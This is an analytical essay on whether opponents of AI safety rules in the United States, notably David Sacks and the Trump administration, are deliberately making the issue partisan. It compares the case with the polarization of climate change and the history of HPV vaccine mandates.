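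Anthropic responded by playing down conflict with the administration. Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said the company was "extremely lined up" with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Nolan (2025), in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*, reported that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, rebutted the charge and aligned himself with Vice President JD Vance. Anthropic would probably not have replied this way if it had wanted Democrats to rally behind it.

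The charge concerned Anthropic's business motives and named no party. The dispute became partisan later that month, after Reid Hoffman, an investor and prominent Democratic donor, defended the company. Sacks treated the defence as further evidence that Anthropic was left-wing and opposed to Trump, according to Transformer's *The AI midterms have already begun*. Conservative influencers joined in after one organization called Anthropic "the wokest AI company". Sacks may have been waiting for a chance to make the dispute partisan, or he may simply have used Hoffman's defence when it came.

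Sacks held the view behind his October charge months before he used it to answer Clark. On a podcast in May 2025, he called superintelligence beyond human control and widespread job losses "legitimate things to worry about", but said people were hyping them without evidence and that Anthropic had an agenda. This account comes from *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), an admiring article on the partisan website Freedom Bunker.

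### Attacks on effective altruists

In November 2025 Sacks extended his attack on Anthropic to its intellectual allies in effective altruism, a movement that encourages people to use evidence to do as much good as possible. Some of its members give priority to preventing catastrophes, including ones caused by AI. Sacks blamed Americans' distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" funded by the movement's billionaires, according to *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025). He relied on research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who traced more than $1 billion in spending on AI's existential risks to a few donors, including Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX.

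Even if the spending is real, it may not explain public opinion. Sacks cited polling in which 83% of people in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39% in the United States, and credited "propaganda money" with shaping the American debate. But the two countries differ in many other ways, including what their media may publish. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and job losses rather than the dangers the billionaires talk about. If the donors had created the public's fears, those fears should be closer to the donors' own.

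Moskovitz's foundation, Open Philanthropy, replied that it supported "thoughtful nonpartisan work" and that leaders across the political spectrum shared its view of the risks. Roytburg does not mention the Democratic Party when describing Sacks's post. Moskovitz and Bankman-Fried had given large sums to Democrats, so Republicans who follow politics closely could have taken their names as a party cue. Other readers would have seen a complaint about rich people buying influence, which can appeal to voters of either party.

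### White House pressure on a Utah Republican

In early 2026, Doug Fiefia, a Republican in the Utah House of Representatives, sponsored HB 286. The bill would have required developers of the most advanced AI models to publish safety and child-protection plans, and would have protected employees who reported dangers. Fiefia's announcement, published in Utah Policy as *Rep. Doug Fiefia introduces legislation to protect children and public*, put support among Utah voters at 90%, though sponsors tend to choose polls that favor their bills. A House committee approved the bill unanimously, according to the law firm Mintz (2026).

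On 12 February the White House Office of Intergovernmental Affairs sent the Republican leader of the Utah Senate a one-sentence memo, *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026), which called the measure "an unfixable bill that goes against the Administration’s AI Agenda". White House officials had also spoken to Fiefia several times over two weeks, urging him to drop the bill, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Axios' source said that in these talks the officials proposed no changes and one said nothing Fiefia could do would satisfy him.

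The administration gave almost no public reasons for opposing the bill. The bill's Republican sponsor in the state Senate told reporters that the White House had raised national-security concerns, but did not explain them when asked, according to the Utah radio station KUER (2026). Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws made an exception for child safety, which was part of the bill's purpose. Model Republic's *Utah's AI bill is everything David Sacks asked for* argued that the campaign contradicted Sacks's own stated goals. Conservatives also criticized the campaign. The Washington Examiner opinion article *Why is the White House trying to kill common-sense AI legislation* (2026) pointed out that the bill created no new agency and gave trial lawyers no new right to sue.

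The House majority leader, Casey Snider, also a Republican, then moved to set the bill aside, and it never received a final vote, according to Utah Public Radio (2026). Fiefia blamed the White House in NPR's *Trump wants a deadlocked Congress to move on AI* (2026). The timing supports his claim, although Snider may have had other reasons and Utah's legislative session is short.

This is good evidence that people in the White House wanted a fairly mild safety rule blocked, but poor evidence that they polarized the issue to do it. They appealed to Republicans in a Republican state to be loyal to a Republican president, rather than stirring up dislike of Democrats. Axios noted that the bill resembled a California law that Sacks had criticized, so officials could have made a partisan attack by calling it California's bill. The memo doesn't make that comparison, though what officials said in private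 is less certain.

### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

Anthropic had a $200 million contract with the Pentagon but refused to let the military use its Claude model for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. After Anthropic rejected the Pentagon's demand to allow any lawful use, Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced on 27 February 2026 that they would remove the company from the government's supply chain. Hegseth formally designated it a supply chain risk on 3 March, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026). The designation stopped contractors from using Anthropic's products in Pentagon work.

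Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" and Hegseth mocked its "defective altruism", according to Reason's *Judge Rejects 'Orwellian Notion' That Anthropic Is a Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Few party cues could be stronger for Republican voters, because Trump is their own president and Anthropic is the AI company most identified with safety. But the government's dispute with Anthropic was over a contract, not a law on testing AI models, and Trump could have used the label simply to punish a company that had defied him.

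Amodei's own explanation for the administration's dislike of Anthropic was closer to punishment for disloyalty to Trump than to an attempt to split the parties over AI rules. In a message to staff that leaked in March, he wrote that "the real reasons" were that Anthropic had not donated to Trump or given him "dictator-style praise". He apologized and said the message did not reflect his considered views, according to Transformer's *What the first AI elections tell us*.

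Two courts reached different conclusions about the government's motives. In August Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that the Pentagon had illegally punished Anthropic for criticizing its views on the use of AI (Associated Press, 2026). In September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel supply chain risk designation under another statute. The majority found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic because the company rejected an essential contract term, not because of its advocacy on AI policy, according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. Anthropic was contesting that decision in November, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

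Even Lin's finding doesn't establish deliberate polarization. A government can retaliate against one critic to frighten others, without caring what Republican voters think of AI safety. If other AI companies became quieter, the designation could weaken support for rules without changing public opinion.

### From "go ahead" to "regulatory capture"

In September 2026 Amodei called for AI companies and the government to slow the development of the most advanced models, and OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed. Sacks replied "go ahead". He said he would support a slowdown if their unreleased models were frightening enough, but that they should stop asking for a waiver of antitrust law and an approval process that would also bind their competitors, according to Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026). If they refused to slow down alone, he would consider the proposal a bid for regulatory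 capture or "an election-season psyop". With the last phrase Sacks hinted at a partisan motive, but most of his post was an argument about market power. Trump went further and called talk of risks to humanity a "HOAX" designed to help China, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic and OpenAI Sound the Alarm on AI Safety* (2026).

Sacks's clearest attempt to link AI rules to Democrats came on a podcast released on 7 November, four days after they won control of Congress. He predicted that they would create a federal department to approve advanced models, and that its officials would use that power to suppress what they considered misinformation, as he believed the government had done during the COVID-19 pandemic. Freedom Bunker's *David Sacks Sounds Alarm Over Democrats’ Most Terrifying Censorship Plan Yet* (2026) quotes him as saying the result would be "a surveillance and censorship state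 that's turbocharged by superintelligence". This could lead Republicans who are still angry about the pandemic to see a technical question about testing as a familiar party dispute.

Some Democrats had proposed such a department. But before the election, Republican senators Ted Cruz and John Thune, the party's Senate leader, had been negotiating with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar over a bill that would let the government block the release of unsafe models. A Republican representative, Nathaniel Moran, had co-sponsored a bill to let the Homeland Security secretary shut AI products down. Sacks described government power over AI models as a Democratic project and left out the Republicans who wanted the government to have some of that power. He may have done so deliberately, or he may have been talking about the Democrats simply because they had just won.

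On 30 November Amodei published a more detailed plan that included mandatory risk assessments, independent audits, evaluators working inside AI companies, and a pause of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a new model to develop the next one. Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture" and argued that it would impose "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" but that makers of many small, specialized models could not. Axios' account of his reply does not mention Democrats.

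The argument about fixed costs is serious. If compliance cost every developer $20 million a year, it would take 0.1% of the revenue of a company earning $20 billion and 40% of the revenue of one earning $50 million. The burden on small firms depends on which companies the law covers. In his September essay, Amodei proposed regulating companies at the frontier, and a law limited to them would cost a small firm nothing. Sacks's objection would be serious again if legislators extended the rules to smaller models, as some safety advocates want because anyone can download such models and remove their guardrails.

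### Other explanations for the attacks

Sacks may believe what he says. He made similar arguments to both friendly and hostile audiences from May 2025 to November 2026. Albergotti (2025) concluded in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* that the dispute reflected a real philosophical divide between Sacks, who thought AI was improving gradually in a competitive market, and Clark, who feared that systems might learn to improve themselves. Other conservatives share Sacks's suspicion of Anthropic. The American Conservative argued in *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* that Amodei's rules would protect established companies. It also said that METR, which evaluates AI models, had received money from a foundation whose co-founder now works at Anthropic and is married to Anthropic's president.

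Even if Sacks sincerely opposes the rules, he could still be polarizing the issue on purpose. Someone who thinks a testing law would give two companies control of the industry and let China take the lead has a strong reason to defeat it by any legal means, including partisan ones.

Commercial rivalry explains some of the money behind the dispute. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Andreessen Horowitz, an investment firm with a stake in OpenAI, fund the industry's main super PAC, Leading the Future. Anthropic has funded a rival network. WYSU (2026) describes this as a contest between companies that compete for staff, customers and capital. Rivalry explains less well why Altman sided with Amodei in the autumn of 2026 and why Sacks attacked them both. It also doesn't explain the pressure on Fiefia, whose bill would have applied to OpenAI as well as Anthropic.

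Safety advocates' own ties to Democrats gave opponents something to react to. Advocates had worked with the Biden administration, and two of their best-known legislative allies, Scott Wiener in California and Alex Bores in New York, were Democrats running for Congress. Leicht agrees that the safety movement made "hasty political alignments". A Republican who attacked the movement for those ties would be responding to an existing partisan association, not creating one. But the White House also opposed a safety bill from a Utah Republican, which suggests that these ties were not the main reason for the opposition.

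Leicht finds it puzzling that Sacks attacks safety advocates so often, because they are probably the most pro-technology of the tech right's opponents. Populists who want to protect jobs from AI or restrict children's use of chatbots are more hostile to the technology itself. Leicht thinks Sacks picks enemies outside the Republican Party because attacking them is safer: "there are no effective altruists in the GOP, no AI safety senators". If Sacks dismissed worries about jobs or children in the same way, powerful Republicans would object and might challenge the tech right's place in Trump's circle.

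On this account, AI safety becomes associated with Democrats as a by-product, because Sacks avoids fighting fellow Republicans and so mostly attacks people on the other side. The explanation fits the contrast between the public abuse of effective altruists and the private approach to Fiefia. It also fits the tech right's weak electoral position. Leicht points out that the tech right brings money and expertise to the Republican coalition but few voters, so it does best on subjects that most people ignore. It therefore has reason to avoid making AI a major party issue, because it could lose control of the policy once the public pays attention.

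Leicht's premise was stronger in 2025, when he wrote, than at the end of 2026. By then Thune and Cruz were negotiating over the power to block dangerous models, so an attack on that power could also hit Republicans. Sacks's November warning about a censorship state was therefore riskier than his earlier attacks, unless he mentioned only Democrats. Both Leicht's explanation and the deliberate-polarization claim predict that Sacks would name the Democrats and leave the Republicans out, so the two are hard to tell apart here.

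### Money for both parties and critics on the right

Leading the Future, the industry's largest political fund, planned from its launch in August 2025 to support friendly candidates in both parties, according to Fortune (2025). In May 2026 it endorsed three Democrats, and its co-leader Josh Vlasto spoke of "putting the politics and extremes aside", according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Spending money to elect Democrats who oppose strict rules would work against any plan to make AI safety a Democratic cause and opposition to it a Republican one.

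This is stronger evidence against a coordinated industry strategy than against a tactic used by individuals. The super PAC wants a national framework to replace state laws, and passing one would take votes from both parties in the Senate. A podcast host or White House adviser who wants to stop a particular bill doesn't need support from both parties. The super PAC may also have politicized AI without dividing the parties over it, since industry-backed spending made the technology more visible to voters, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026).

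Populist Republicans complicate the claim in a different way. In Semafor's *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, Michael Toscano of the conservative Institute for Family Studies blamed the unpopularity of Trump's AI policy on an adviser who represents "Big Tech", meaning Sacks. Transformer's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* had already described AI as a source of conflict between Trump's populist supporters and his technology advisers in 2025. These critics show that scepticism of AI companies is not yet a purely Democratic position, but opponents of AI rules may still have tried to make it one. If anything, a revolt on the right gives Sacks a motive to remind Republicans that Democrats also want the rules.

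### How well each premise holds up

There is good evidence that some people in power want to block particular safety rules. The White House opposed Fiefia's bill without offering any terms, and Sacks has rejected pre-release approval in several forms. But neither opposes every restriction. Trump signed an order for voluntary testing in June 2026, and Sacks said he would support the leading companies if they chose to slow down. Freedom Bunker reports that the Commerce Department cut off foreigners' access to two Anthropic models that month on national-security grounds. The administration seems to oppose binding rules that it doesn't administer more than it opposes control over AI.

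There is no comparable evidence that these people expect partisan division to block AI rules, and no strategy memo or admission like McConnell's has become public. Sacks and Trump's other advisers presumably know that a bill without Republican support would struggle in the Senate, but that doesn't mean they are planning around it. The administration also wants a federal law to override state rules, which is evidence against such a plan because a partisan fight could block that law too.

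Sacks and Trump have both acted in ways likely to create division. The "radical left" label and the warning about a Democratic censorship state are the best examples, because each man could have made a non-partisan argument but used a party label instead. The other episodes are weaker examples. The October 2025 charge became partisan only after Hoffman intervened, the attack on effective altruists named donors, and the approach to Utah relied on Republican loyalty. The pattern suggests that Sacks and Trump use partisan language when it suits them, and probably understand its effects, but it does not show a sustained campaign to create division.

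It is unknown whether any of this has worked. The bill that stalled, in Utah, did so without a partisan campaign. Republican leaders in the Senate were negotiating over the power to block unsafe models more than a year after Sacks began attacking Anthropic, and the polls on Republican voters' concern are too ambiguous to show an effect. An experiment could test for one by describing the Senate bill to Republican voters and randomly adding Sacks's argument about fixed costs, his warning about Democratic censorship, or neither. If only the warning about Democrats lowered support, the drop would be due to the party label, but the experiment would not show why Sacks used it.

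## Climate change as the main precedent

Around 1990, Republicans and Democrats in the United States held similar views on protecting the environment, but by 2026 few subjects divided them more than climate change. People who fear that AI safety will become partisan often point to this history but disagree about its cause. Some blame the companies and think tanks that spread doubt about climate science. Others think Democratic leaders drove Republicans away by championing the issue. If the companies were mainly responsible, AI safety advocates have most to fear from their opponents, but if Democratic leaders were, advocates and their allies could split the parties on their own.

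### How the gap opened

In the 1970s, Democrats were about 10 points more likely than Republicans to say that the government spent too little on the environment. Support for more spending rose in both parties during the 1980s, faster among Republicans, and the gap had closed by the end of the decade. These figures come from a long-running academic survey cited in *Environmentalism in the United States Is Unusually Partisan*, which Jeffrey Heninger wrote for AI Impacts while studying this history for lessons about AI. Republican leaders also supported environmental treaties at the time. Under President Reagan, the Senate unanimously ratified the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer. In 1992, with President George H. W. Bush's support, it approved the United Nations' framework treaty on climate change without recording individual votes. Republican voters' support for environmental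 spending then fell steeply over two decades, while Democratic support barely changed.

*How Liberal Elites Have Cued Climate Polarization*, a Breakthrough Institute essay by the political scientists Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula, reports that Democratic and Republican voters differed little on global warming itself before the debate over the 1997 Kyoto Protocol. The Clinton administration campaigned that autumn for the treaty, which limited rich countries' greenhouse gas emissions. Surveys taken before and after the campaign found no overall change in opinion, because strong Democrats had moved towards the administration's position and strong Republicans away from it. The party gap in the share of voters who worried a great deal about climate change grew from 14 points in 2000 to 49 in 2017.

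The table shows how many people in each party think human activity is the main cause of warming. The figures come from Gallup's *Climate Change Concern Near Its High Point in U.S* and the Pew Research Center report *Americans Are Increasingly Pessimistic About Avoiding the Worst Effects of Climate Change* (Kennedy and Pula, 2026).

| Survey | Democrats | Republicans | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
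| Gallup, 2001 | 72% | 52% | 20 |
| Gallup, 2026 | 90% | 28% | 62 |
| Pew, 2016 | 66% | 20% | 46 |
| Pew, 2026 | 75% | 21% | 54 |

Pew's percentages are lower partly because it lets people answer that they are not sure or that there is no solid evidence of warming.

In Gallup's figures, the gap grew by 42 points, 24 from Republicans and 18 from Democrats, so Republicans reacting against Democrats can explain little more than half of the growth. Some of the Democratic rise may be a reaction against Republicans. The share of Democrats who worried a great deal averaged 49% between 2009 and 2016 and 69% from 2017, the year Donald Trump took office. Voters also changed parties over those 25 years, so part of each shift is probably partisan sorting.

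### Doubt from companies and think tanks

In *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), the historians of science Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway argued that organized deception caused widespread climate denial. In the Breakthrough Institute essay's summary of their case, conservative think tanks, industry groups, politicians and a few contrarian scientists misled the public for decades, and journalists unwittingly helped by giving both sides equal treatment. The book traces similar methods back to the dispute over tobacco smoke.

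Fossil fuel and manufacturing companies formed the Global Climate Coalition in 1989 to oppose limits on emissions. It spent tens of millions of dollars on advertising and political donations before it disbanded in 2001. *Defeating Kyoto* (McCright and Dunlap, 2003) examines the conservative think tanks that took up the same cause between 1990 and 1997. The think tanks worked with a small group of sceptical scientists known for their ties to the fossil fuel industry. After Republicans won control of Congress in 1994, these scientists appeared more often in newspapers and at congressional hearings. Committees began to hear from about as many sceptics as mainstream climate scientists.

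McCright and Dunlap call this movement a major reason the United States never ratified the Kyoto Protocol. But in July 1997, months before negotiators finished the treaty, senators of both parties voted 95 to 0 against any agreement that limited American emissions without also limiting those of developing countries, or that would seriously harm the economy. The treaty therefore had poor prospects before most voters had divided by party, even though 1998 polls found that a strong majority of Americans wanted the Senate to ratify it. Opponents of AI rules now make a similar argument about China, which could persuade legislators of both parties without any partisan campaign.

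The timing of opposition to climate policy suggests that it was strategic. Elsasser and Dunlap (2013) describe a campaign that worked hardest to block it when major action seemed imminent. Schattschneider's account of political conflict would predict this, since opponents have most reason to widen a fight when they are about to lose it.

The most famous document from this period is a 2002 memo in which the pollster Frank Luntz advised Republicans on how to talk about the environment. In a passage that PBS read to him in an interview, he warned that voters would change their views on global warming if they came to believe the science was settled. He therefore advised Republicans to "make the lack of scientific certainty a primary issue" (quoted in *Frank Luntz On How To Pass A Climate Bill*, The New Republic). In the interview, Luntz denied having written anything for the Bush administration.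 He later worked with the Environmental Defense Fund on polling about climate legislation.

The memo is good evidence of a plan to spread doubt, but not of one to divide the parties. Luntz thought the environment was probably Republicans' most vulnerable issue. He told them to start by showing they cared about it, to praise parks and clean water, and to avoid the label "anti-environment". He also preferred "climate change" to "global warming" because it sounded less frightening. A candidate who followed this advice would have sounded more like a Democrat, reassuring swing voters while leaving emissions unregulated. *AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause* claims that industry spent decades making climate policy look left-wing, but Luntz's advice was closer to hiding the difference between the parties.

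### Messages from Democratic leaders

Merkley and Stecula (2020) argue instead, in *Party Cues in the News*, that Republicans became sceptical of climate science largely because they kept hearing Democrats endorse it. To test this, they combined nearly 200 opinion polls into a quarterly measure of scepticism from 2001 to 2014 and an annual one starting in 1986. They then used software to analyse news stories for messages from each party's leaders and for other possible influences, and compared the trends.

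Democratic leaders dominated political coverage of climate change, at times appearing in more than half of news stories about it. Since the 1990s, at least 90% of their messages had supported climate science or action. Republican leaders appeared less and less after 2001, eventually in fewer than 10% of stories. While George W. Bush was president, under 20% of Republican messages cast doubt on the science. Al Gore, the former Democratic vice president, released his documentary *An Inconvenient Truth* in 2006, when 75% of Republicans viewed him unfavourably. The next year he featured in more than half of Fox News stories on climate change.

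Groups that denied climate change received much less attention. Merkley and Stecula found them in no more than a quarter of climate stories between 1984 and 2014. The share of stories that stressed scientific uncertainty fell from about 45% during the Kyoto debate to about 10% in 2014. Yet Republican voters grew more sceptical over the same period, and their scepticism tended to rise after Democratic messages increased.

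Merkley and Stecula also ran an experiment with 3,000 Americans recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Republicans who saw Democratic politicians endorse climate science expressed more sceptical views afterwards. This is direct evidence of a negative-cue effect, though it concerns beliefs about science rather than support for regulation. The Breakthrough Institute essay reports the direction of the effect but not its size. Even a large effect in a single session would not show how much of the national partisan gap built up this way.

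The historical evidence is weaker than the experiment because Democrats appear in the news most when they are proposing something. The years after 2006 included a serious attempt to cap emissions and a deep recession. Republicans might have become more sceptical because the proposed remedy looked expensive, whoever sponsored it. Republican leaders' messages also changed. In President Obama's second term, the leaders opposed climate science or policy in more than 40% of their messages, so some voters were probably following their own party.

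Counting messages can also understate the influence of organized denial. George Marshall, who founded the charity Climate Outreach, replied in the Breakthrough Institute's *Debate* that oil companies and think tanks had supplied the arguments that filled a gap in the public's understanding. He thinks a confident denier with a good story persuades more people than a nervous scientist full of caveats.

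Tesler (2017), in *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)*, helps to rule out a general distrust of science as the explanation for conservatives' doubts about climate change. Conservatives who followed the news more closely were more likely to doubt climate change, but following the news had no effect on their views of evolution. Tesler concludes that political leaders' rhetoric was a large cause of the doubt. This could be because conservatives followed their own leaders, because they reacted against Democrats, or both.

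The industry campaign and the Democratic messages probably worked together. Merkley and Stecula accept that the campaign may have influenced Republican officeholders, even if it rarely reached voters directly. If donors and think tanks discouraged Republican politicians from supporting climate action, Democrats were left as its main political advocates, and Republican voters saw few leaders of their own party support it. Companies could then have benefited from a backlash they had unintentionally made more likely.

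### Whether environmentalists could have avoided the split

Heninger puts more weight on the choice of allies. *Environmentalism's Partisanship* summarizes his argument that climate scientists and environmentalists sought alliances with Democrats in the 1980s and early 1990s and neglected Republicans who were still receptive. Flawed proposals then gave fossil fuel companies an opportunity to ally with Republicans. In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed an energy tax that covered even nuclear and hydroelectric power, which emit little carbon dioxide. It then added so many exemptions for particular industries that the tax lost its purpose. Republicans campaigned against the tax and won the House in 1994. The final Kyoto treaty exempted developing countries, although the Senate had unanimously opposed exempting them.

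Heninger reaches this conclusion partly by eliminating alternatives. Republicans already believed in small government under Reagan, when environmental protection had support from both parties, so ideology alone can't explain the later split. General hostility between parties can't explain it either. France and South Korea have intense party conflict but almost none over the environment, and across 14 countries Heninger found no correlation between overall party conflict and party conflict over the environment. With so few countries, though, only a fairly strong correlation could be distinguished from chance.

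*A review of Why Did Environmentalism Become Partisan?* finds the causal argument unconvincing. The reviewer sees little evidence that environmentalists focused only on Democrats, or that courting Republicans would have changed the outcome. The reviewer instead proposes that environmentalists and fossil fuel companies had irreconcilable interests and were both powerful enough to gain a major party's support. On this account, the conflict became partisan in the 1990s because that was when governments first proposed policies that would seriously cut the companies' profits.

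The clash of interests explains the timing well, but it does not easily explain why Britain, which had a large oil industry, had no significant partisan gap on climate. American companies may have had more influence because they could give more to campaigns. In AI Impacts' *Advice for Activists from the History of Environmentalism*, Heninger warns against learning too much from one movement. The evidence for a modest version of his claim, that the alliances and the design of the proposals made the split worse, is stronger than the evidence that environmentalists could have prevented it.

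### What one party passed and how long it lasted

Bills to set a national limit on emissions failed in Congress despite some support from both parties. In 2003 the Republican John McCain and the Democrat Joe Lieberman proposed a cap with tradable permits, and the Senate rejected it by 55 votes to 43. A similar bill by Lieberman and the Republican John Warner won 48 votes to end debate in 2008, 12 short of the 60 needed. In 2009 the House narrowly passed another cap with eight Republicans in favour and 44 Democrats against, but the Senate never voted on it.

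No Republican in either chamber voted for the Inflation Reduction Act of August 2022, the largest federal investment in climate policy, and Vice President Kamala Harris broke a tie in the Senate. Early official estimates put its energy and climate spending at about $370 billion over ten years, much of it in tax credits. Democrats avoided a filibuster by using budget reconciliation, but they still needed the vote of every Democratic senator. Because they needed his vote, Joe Manchin of West Virginia had been able to make them drop a plan to charge power companies that moved too slowly to clean electricity.

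Republicans reversed much of the law less than three years later, in the same tax and spending bill from which the Senate had removed the moratorium on state AI laws. They too used reconciliation, and Vice President JD Vance broke the tie in the Senate. The bill ended tax credits for electric cars within months and phased out those for wind and solar power early, but it kept credits for nuclear power, geothermal energy and batteries. In 2024, 18 House Republicans had asked their leaders not to repeal all the energy credits because companies had already begun investing in their districts. Their concerns may have helped some credits survive, but most of the group still in the House voted for the bill.

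The Inflation Reduction Act was therefore easier to undo than a law whose repeal takes 60 Senate votes. But even a short-lived law can have lasting effects, since a later Congress can't easily reverse spending or construction that has already happened. A requirement to test AI models may have fewer lasting effects. If Congress repealed it, companies could stop testing the next day, though they would keep any methods they had developed.

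Executive action was even less stable. Obama brought the United States into the Paris climate agreement, Trump withdrew, Biden rejoined and Trump withdrew again. Kennedy and Pula also list weaker power plant emission limits and fuel efficiency standards among the second Trump administration's changes. Trump also revoked Biden's AI order when he returned to office.

Heninger concludes that partisanship made environmental laws harder to pass and government policy more erratic. The record fits that view, but later environmental measures were also more costly to the economy. Replacing the chemicals that damage the ozone layer was much cheaper than replacing coal and oil, so some of the later failures would probably have happened without a partisan split. The emissions caps proposed in the 2000s failed even though they had Republican sponsors. A climate law did pass on a party-line vote, but it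 then lost many of its provisions. Climate history therefore doesn't show that a cross-party approach succeeds whenever a partisan one fails.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

Republican voters' wariness of AI is weak protection against a partisan split over it. In 1990 more than 70% of voters in each party wanted more environmental spending, and in 2001 most Republicans still believed that people were causing global warming. By one rough measure, AI is already about as divisive as climate change was in 2001. The parties differed by 22 points in September 2026 on whether AI was developing too quickly, compared with 20 points in 2001 on the cause of warming. The two survey questions are too different to show that AI will follow the same course, but Heninger's comparison of AI safety with climate change in the 1980s now looks dated.

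AI may cause harms that are easier to see than those of climate change. An investigator can sometimes trace a cyberattack or dangerous advice to a particular AI system, whereas scientists can usually say only that warming made a storm or drought more likely or more severe. Direct experience affects opinion a little. Gallup found that worry about climate change rose by at least five points in three years with unusually warm winters. But in 2026 only 22% of Republicans told Pew that climate change was harming Americans a great deal or quite a bit. Even if AI harms are visible, people could still disagree about the remedy, and the most severe harms might occur without smaller ones as an early warning.

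The AI industry is less united than the fossil fuel industry was when it formed the Global Climate Coalition. Anthropic and the backers of Leading the Future fund rival political groups, and some leading AI companies have asked for rules. Carbon limits also reduce sales of the fossil fuel industry's main product, whereas an AI company can test a model and still sell it. If a clash of interests drove the parties apart on climate, testing rules should divide them less than a ban on superintelligence or a long halt to training would.

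Republicans also hear about AI risk from a wider range of people than they did about climate change. Company executives, some Republican senators and conservative populists have all called for safeguards, so the cause has no single spokesman as partisan as Gore. This should weaken any backlash against Democrats, as long as Republican supporters of safeguards keep speaking. But President Trump has called talk of AI's risks to humanity a hoax, which is a clearer signal than George W. Bush's White House gave Republican voters on climate change.

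A durable law could matter less if the danger develops quickly. *Notes from the other existential risk*, an essay by a climate campaigner, points out that some AI risks may develop much faster than the long-term effects of climate change. Suppose one party can pass a strict rule that lowers the yearly chance of catastrophe by 1 percentage point but lasts only three years. A milder rule with support from both parties lowers it by 0.3 points and lasts 20 years. If the danger is constant for 20 years, the milder rule prevents about 6 points of risk and the strict rule prevents 3. If all the danger falls in the first three years, the strict rule still prevents 3 points, but the milder one prevents only 0.9. These figures are invented, and the comparison assumes that the party can pass the strict rule.

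Climate change is also much less partisan in many other countries. Heninger cites a 2021 survey in which Pew asked people in 17 advanced economies whether they would change how they lived to reduce the effects of warming. In seven of them, including Britain, France and Japan, left and right did not differ significantly. The American gap was almost twice as wide as the next largest. These answers don't prove that left and right agreed on policy. Still, one could reasonably argue that American polarization has done limited damage because the rest of the world can cut emissions without the United States.

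That argument is weaker for AI. The United States produces roughly an eighth of the world's carbon dioxide, but most of the companies that train the most capable AI models are American. The European Union can set conditions for models sold in Europe, but it has less power over models that American companies use only internally in the United States. Chinese companies are the main developers outside American control. A formal treaty to limit AI in both the United States and China would need a two-thirds vote in the Senate, the same requirement that kept the Kyoto Protocol from reaching a vote.

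## Vaccines, food, the internet and cryptocurrency compared

Climate change alone can't show which of its many features made it partisan. Seven other disputes had varied results. Politicians and voters both divided by party over COVID-19, only politicians did over internet rules, and hardly anyone did over genetically modified food or the ozone layer.

### Hepatitis B and HPV

Hepatitis B and the human papillomavirus (HPV) both spread through sex and can cause cancer. In the 1990s American states began requiring the hepatitis B vaccine for schoolchildren, with little public argument. Dozens of states later considered bills to require the HPV vaccine, and all but one rejected them. The legal scholar Dan Kahan argued in *A Risky Science Communication Environment for Vaccines* (2013) that the HPV vaccine became controversial because of how its maker introduced it. *A Tale of Two Vaccines* (Kahan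 and Landrum, 2017) compares the two cases in more detail.

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) recommended the hepatitis B vaccine for all infants in 1991. State health boards then added it to the list of shots required for school, a job that legislatures had long delegated to them. Interest groups had little reason to campaign because they have little influence over these boards. Most parents probably first heard about the vaccine from their child's doctor.

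Merck asked for fast-track approval of its HPV vaccine, Gardasil. Fast-track approval is reserved for serious diseases, and only women were known to face a serious enough risk, so the 2006 approval covered only girls and women. Newspapers ran stories about a "promiscuity" vaccine for 11-year-old girls. Merck also lobbied legislatures to require the shot for school. It drafted bills and paid for lobbying by Women in Government, a group known for supporting sex education and opposing limits on abortion. It also gave money to Rick Perry, the Republican governor of Texas, who had a strong following among religious conservatives. In February 2007, Perry ordered the first state mandate. Reporters uncovered the payments, Merck ended its campaign, and the Republican-controlled legislature overturned Perry's order.

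Kahan and Landrum suggest that Merck hurried because GlaxoSmithKline was about to launch a rival vaccine. Regulators would probably have approved Gardasil for both sexes within about three years, and groups on the religious right had promised not to oppose the vaccine if states didn't make it compulsory. Virginia passed a mandate after Merck agreed to open a factory there, but *The feminization of HPV* notes that parents can opt out so easily that nobody can enforce it. Rhode Island added the vaccine in 2015 through its health department, the route that had worked for hepatitis B.

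The main supporting evidence is an experiment that Kahan ran with Geoffrey Cohen, who had conducted the welfare studies on party cues, and three others. They sorted about 1,500 Americans by cultural outlook. People who valued traditional gender roles and individual choice tended to think the HPV vaccine's risks outweighed its benefits, while people with more egalitarian views tended to think the opposite. The two groups disagreed more when given balanced scientific information. The researchers then attributed the arguments to invented experts whose values were close to or far from the reader's. When each expert took the side that readers expected from someone with those values, the groups disagreed even more. When an expert who shared the reader's values argued for the unexpected side, the division disappeared.

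### Objections to the vaccine comparison

The difference in vaccination rates is weaker evidence than it looks. Kahan reported that 33% of adolescent girls and 7% of boys had completed the HPV series, while about 90% of children had received the hepatitis B vaccine. But most states required the hepatitis B vaccine for school and almost none required the HPV vaccine, so the figures partly reflect differences in mandates. The CDC also began recommending the HPV vaccine for all boys only in 2011. By 2023 about six in ten teenagers were up to date on it, although very few states required it.

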